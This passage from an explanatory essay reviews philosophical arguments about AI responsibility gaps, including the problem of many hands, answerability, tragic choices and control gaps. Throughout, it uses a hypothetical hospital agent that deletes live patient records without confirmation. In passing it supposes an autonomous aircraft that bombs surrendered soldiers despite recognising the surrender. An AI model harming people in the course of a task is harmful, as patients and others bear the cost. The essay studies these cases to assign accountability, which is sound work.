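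Tollon considers one way to reduce that dissatisfaction, which Tigard proposed in a later paper. Machines could have "technological answerability", the capacity to recognise when people want an answer and to give one. For example, a film service might tell a customer that it recommended a series because of her viewing history and a sponsorship deal. Tollon warns that companies could use such answers to satisfy people while hiding ethical problems in the design. In the hospital case, a clear and sympathetic message from the agent might satisfy the family, who would then never ask why the factory setting let it delete duplicates without confirmation.

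### An old problem with a new machine

*Uncovering the Gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2024) argues that the AI responsibility gap is really one of two older problems. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The other is whether a group itself can be responsible. The paper is an extended abstract, and a 2025 journal article with the same title develops it.

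1. An AI system either can be morally responsible or cannot.
2. If it can, it and the people around it should be understood as a collective agent, and the question is how such a collective can be responsible.
3. If it cannot, only people can be responsible, and the question is how to divide responsibility among many of them.
4. So AI does not create a responsibility gap of its own.

The reduction fits most real agents. Hundreds of people may have helped make the model inside the hospital's agent, and others built the product, sold it, bought it and set its permissions. Disasters with many contributors went unpunished long before AI. Da Silva retells the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, drowning nearly 200 people. An official inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy, but the courts found nobody seriously enough at fault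 to receive what seemed a fitting penalty.

Another of Pettit's examples shows that a group of only three people can create an answerability gap without any machine. In his version, a committee decides on a pay cut to fund safety equipment. Suppose instead that three hospital directors must decide whether the agent may run unsupervised. Their rule is to allow it only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

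| | Is the staff shortage serious enough? | Is the agent reliable enough? | Are the backups good enough? | Would this director allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule allows it |

Every director thinks the agent should not run unsupervised, but the rule lets it run anyway. Each can give the family reasons for three votes, but none can justify the result, because none believed it was right. Pettit proposes holding the group itself responsible. The directors could also answer for adopting the rule and for keeping quiet when they saw the result.

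Reducing the gap to older problems therefore shows that some gaps would remain without AI, but it closes neither kind. It does suggest where to look for remedies. Since 2008, for example, British courts have been able to convict an organisation of corporate manslaughter when gross failures in how its senior managers ran it cause a death. After a death involving an AI agent, a prosecutor could charge the organisation without first choosing one employee to blame, but the offence would not apply if everyone had been careful.

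There is also a counterexample to the reduction. An engineer might build, test and run an agent entirely alone and take every reasonable precaution, yet the agent causes a death that nobody could have predicted. If the argument from lack of control works at all, it works here, although only one person is involved. Llorca Albareda could reply that hardly any real agent has a single maker. That is true, and it makes the reduction a good guide to practice, but it does not show that the machine's autonomy never matters. Llorca Albareda does grant that AI adds something new, because people now have to be responsible for enormous datasets and for the criteria used in training, and because the systems are everywhere. In the hospital case, for example, the family might ask why the training rewarded the agent for freeing space quickly.

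Oimann and Tollon trace the dispute to a disagreement that P. F. Strawson started in 1962. On one view, facts about a person's control and knowledge settle whether they are responsible, and resentment is at best a good guide to those facts. On the other, which many philosophers find in Strawson, people are responsible because others treat them as responsible in the practice of resenting, forgiving and thanking one another. Sparrow and Himmelreich both argue from the first view, although they disagree about the gap. Tigard and Coeckelbergh argue from the second. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who holds the second view and believes in a gap, and they think the two sides have been talking past each other.

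This is a useful diagnosis, and Oimann and Tollon explicitly take no position on whether gaps exist. But their account of the debate is less reliable in places. They put Danaher among those who doubt the responsibility gap, although he argued that robots would leave people with no one who deserves punishment. The combination they could not find is also not absurd. A practice might include the expectation that someone be condemned when a person is wrongly killed, even if there is nobody whom condemnation fits.

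Starting from the practice also has an awkward consequence, as they point out. If being responsible depends on how people respond, and surveys find that many people do blame machines, then perhaps the hospital's agent is responsible after all. A defender can say that blame is not fitting because the agent cannot understand it. But that makes responsibility depend on a capacity again, much as Sparrow assumed.

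### Gaps that do no harm

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) allows that there may be responsibility gaps, but he asks when they occur and argues against worrying about them. His main example is an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not control or predict what it would do, but she is obviously to blame because she was negligent. Königs concludes that gaps can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, which he calls a plausibility constraint.

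1. An AI system's autonomy excuses nobody who was careless or malicious.
2. So responsibility gaps arise, if at all, only when everyone took due care.
3. Blame, damages and punishment prevent harm by discouraging carelessness and malice.
4. So when there is a gap, nobody escapes a penalty that would have prevented harm.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the public record suggests that it matters. In the Tempe crash and in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, people failed to take precautions available to them, so calling these cases responsibility gaps excuses someone who was responsible.

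Königs also challenges believers in gaps to describe conduct that would be blameworthy if it led an ordinary machine to do harm, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous. The hospital case may be an example. Suppose the developer had sold an ordinary clean-up script that always deletes the second of two similar folders. Releasing it without reading the code would be careless, because a reviewer could have found the line that does this and seen the danger. A neural network contains no such line, so an engineer who tests it thoroughly may have done all that anyone could ask. If so, nobody is at fault when it makes the same wrong deletion.

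A sceptic can fairly reply that it may be careless to use an agent nobody can inspect for a job that a readable script could do. That will sometimes be right, but at other times only the agent could do the work, or the script would have made more mistakes. So there probably are cases of the kind Königs asks for, but anyone who claims to be in such a case should have to explain why they chose the agent.

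The third premise leaves out the number of agents in use. Blaming people for carelessness gives them a reason to use each agent carefully, but no reason to use fewer agents. A hospital that expects no consequences as long as it is careful may run fifty agents where five would do, and some patients will be harmed despite the care. Königs could answer with his suggestion that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even when they are not to blame. That would put a price on every extra agent, but part of the incentive to prevent harm would then come from compensation instead of blame.

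Sparrow's main objection to autonomous weapons was about respect for the people they kill, not incentives. Königs replies that people can show respect in other ways, such as building a monument to the dead or observing a minute's silence, and that saving even one life matters more than sending a respectful message. He thinks convention largely determines what an act expresses, and that people can change conventions.

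A monument, one of these substitutes, might partly replace condemnation by publicly marking that the dead mattered, but the patient's family would not learn from it why the hospital left the agent running overnight. Königs says at the start that he is discussing accountability, so he has made no mistake, but it would go too far to conclude from his argument that responsibility gaps are harmless in general.

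Königs's argument depends on answerability. He holds that the family need not worry about the absence of blame if everyone took due care, but they cannot know whether everyone did until the people involved have given their reasons and someone has checked them. Königs concedes that it is hard to say what due care requires with a new technology, and that some people will be blamed too much and others too little. He calls this a problem of knowledge, because the responsible person exists but others fail to identify them. Developers' answers matter more when it is harder to tell the careful ones from the careless ones.

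Marc Champagne, one of the two philosophers who proposed signing for blame in advance, replies to Königs in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025). He argues that a responsibility gap that leaves everyone unmoved makes no more sense than "calamities that happen but don't bother anyone". This is a reasonable point about words, because calling something a gap suggests that something ought to fill it. But Königs had already said that on such a definition he would claim that there are no gaps. No definition can settle their remaining disagreement, which is about whether anyone *ought* to be to blame for a harm that everyone tried properly to prevent.

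Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025) takes a position close to Königs's, that responsibility gaps exist but are neither new nor a reason against developing AI. When a well-maintained machine of an older kind kills someone, people may also find nobody to blame, but they do not usually conclude that the machine should not have been built. The comparison holds better for blame than for explanation. After a boiler explosion, engineers can normally work out which part failed, and the owner can say why the boiler was there. With an opaque AI agent, engineers may be unable to work out what failed, so the victim's family may learn less about the cause of the death, even if blame is no harder to assign.

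### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher warned about a retribution gap in 2016, but in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) he argued that some responsibility gaps are beneficial. His argument concerns decisions in which every option wrongs or harms someone. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed left and two patients who will probably die without it. As Da Silva explains, Danaher sees three ways to deal with such a choice. People can deny that it is tragic, make it and bear the burden, or hand it to somebody or something else.

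1. Some choices do serious harm whichever option people take.
2. Making such a choice burdens the person who makes it with guilt and anguish, even if they choose well.
3. A machine can make the choice without suffering in this way.
4. So it is sometimes better to let a machine choose, even if nobody is then responsible for the result.

This view is humane in some ways. A doctor whose decisions led to several patients' deaths in a bad week may become worse at the job, or leave it, and nobody gains from the doctor's distress. Danaher also thinks delegation can help people do what they ought to do when they would otherwise avoid the decision, though he does not recommend it for every tragic choice.

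But the argument justifies only sparing the doctor blame and guilt. The family of the patient who lost the bed may still want to know why the other patient got it, and whether the reason was age, the chance of survival or the order of arrival. Somebody chose those criteria, or chose to let a model learn them. A good tragic choice is one that people can defend with reasons, so it would be odd if delegating the choice to a machine removed the duty to give those reasons. If the hospital said only that the computer had decided, it would be using the machine to avoid answering for the decision, as well as to spare the doctor anguish.

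The argument does not apply to the deleted records. The deletion was a mistake about which files were duplicates, so nobody faced a tragic choice between keeping the patient's prescription and freeing disk space, and no one was spared a painful decision.

### Control gaps

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that harm by an autonomous machine never leaves a responsibility gap. They think participants in the debate have misidentified the problem.

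1. Either the harm was blameless or it was not.
2. If it was blameless, blaming someone would be inappropriate, so no blame is missing.
3. If it was not blameless, someone is indirectly to blame for it, such as a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator.
4. So there is no harm for which someone ought to be blamed and nobody can be.

These sceptics think people should worry about whether the machine is safe enough. Its makers ought to build it so that the risk it poses is morally acceptable, and if they do not, there is a control gap. This view directs attention to a problem that people can fix before anyone dies. In the hospital, a control gap existed as soon as an agent that could mistake live records for duplicates had permission to delete records without asking, whether or not a patient was ever harmed.

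The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that if no person did anything wrong, no wrong was done. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps will say that an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendered soldiers does something that deserves condemnation, even if everyone who built and commanded it was careful. Sceptics who reply that the bombing was blameless because nobody is to blame would be assuming what their argument is supposed to prove.

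A later paper by Veluwenkamp, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split in two. "Epistemic responsibility gaps" concern knowing who is responsible, and "control misalignments" concern who has control. The split would help the hospital's investigators because each problem would need a different remedy. Better records might show who set the agent's permissions, but would not give the manager the authority to change them. However, neither concept covers whether the people responsible give reasons for what they did. The investigators might know exactly who was responsible and find that the right people had control, while the family was still waiting for those people to explain themselves.

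*Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence* (2022) also questions the framing, suggesting that gaps seem to appear only when people simplify the situation and treat a tool as a sort of agent. "The agent decided to delete the records" makes it sound as though a decision-maker is missing, while "The hospital ran software that deleted the records" does not. The second description is often better for finding out whom to question, but it is less informative about what happened between 18:03 and 20:49 on the evening of the deletion, when the software compared folders and chose what to do next while no person was making decisions about them.

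*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) also denied that responsibility is the crucial moral question about autonomous weapons, and proposed asking whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. The same question applies to the hospital. If the agent saves the hospital a technician's wages and the patients bear the risk of its mistakes, the patients can ask what they get in return. People who decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to whom, have to justify that decision to those who bear the risk. A theory that replaces responsibility gaps with questions about risk therefore makes blame less important but gives people more to answer for.

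### When everyone took due care

Many sceptics' arguments depend on finding a negligent developer, commander or regulator. This works well while the technology is new and people skip obvious precautions. It will probably work less often as standards for testing and supervising agents become clearer and more companies meet them, because a larger share of the remaining harm will happen despite reasonable care.

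The best argument that something is missing in such cases is a comparison between the agent and the person it replaced. On Himmelreich's definition, there is a responsibility gap only if a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. Königs objects that whether the human would have been responsible depends on details the definition leaves out, since some people who did the same thing would have an excuse. In the hospital case, the human could be a night technician who had to free the same disk space, saw that the dates on the two folders differed, and deleted one anyway because checking was a nuisance. The technician would be to blame. If the hospital then gives the job to an agent, which receives the same information about the dates and deletes the same folder, nobody is to blame.

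A sceptic can answer with the example of lifts, which once had human operators. A passenger hurt when an operator carelessly closed the gate could blame the operator. After automatic doors replaced operators, some injuries were nobody's fault. Few people would think that passengers were wronged by having nobody to blame, especially if they were now less likely to be hurt.

How well this comparison works depends on what the agent did. A door that closes on someone has malfunctioned, and an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake is fairly similar. It is harder to see Sparrow's aircraft as malfunctioning, because he supposes that it recognised the surrender and had reasons for ignoring it. The more an agent's conduct resembles a choice to harm someone, the less satisfying it is to be told that a machine went wrong. An agent that registers a danger to patients and gives it no weight falls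 between these cases. People who see that as a product fault will side with the sceptics, while people who see it as callous conduct with no callous person behind it will think that blame is missing.

But the lift comparison doesn't excuse anyone from answering. It depends on automatic lifts being safe enough to justify the change, and somebody had to establish that. The hospital likewise has to be able to say how often its technicians used to delete the wrong files, how often the agent does, and how serious the mistakes are in each case. If nobody asked, the hospital can't yet claim that everyone took due care.
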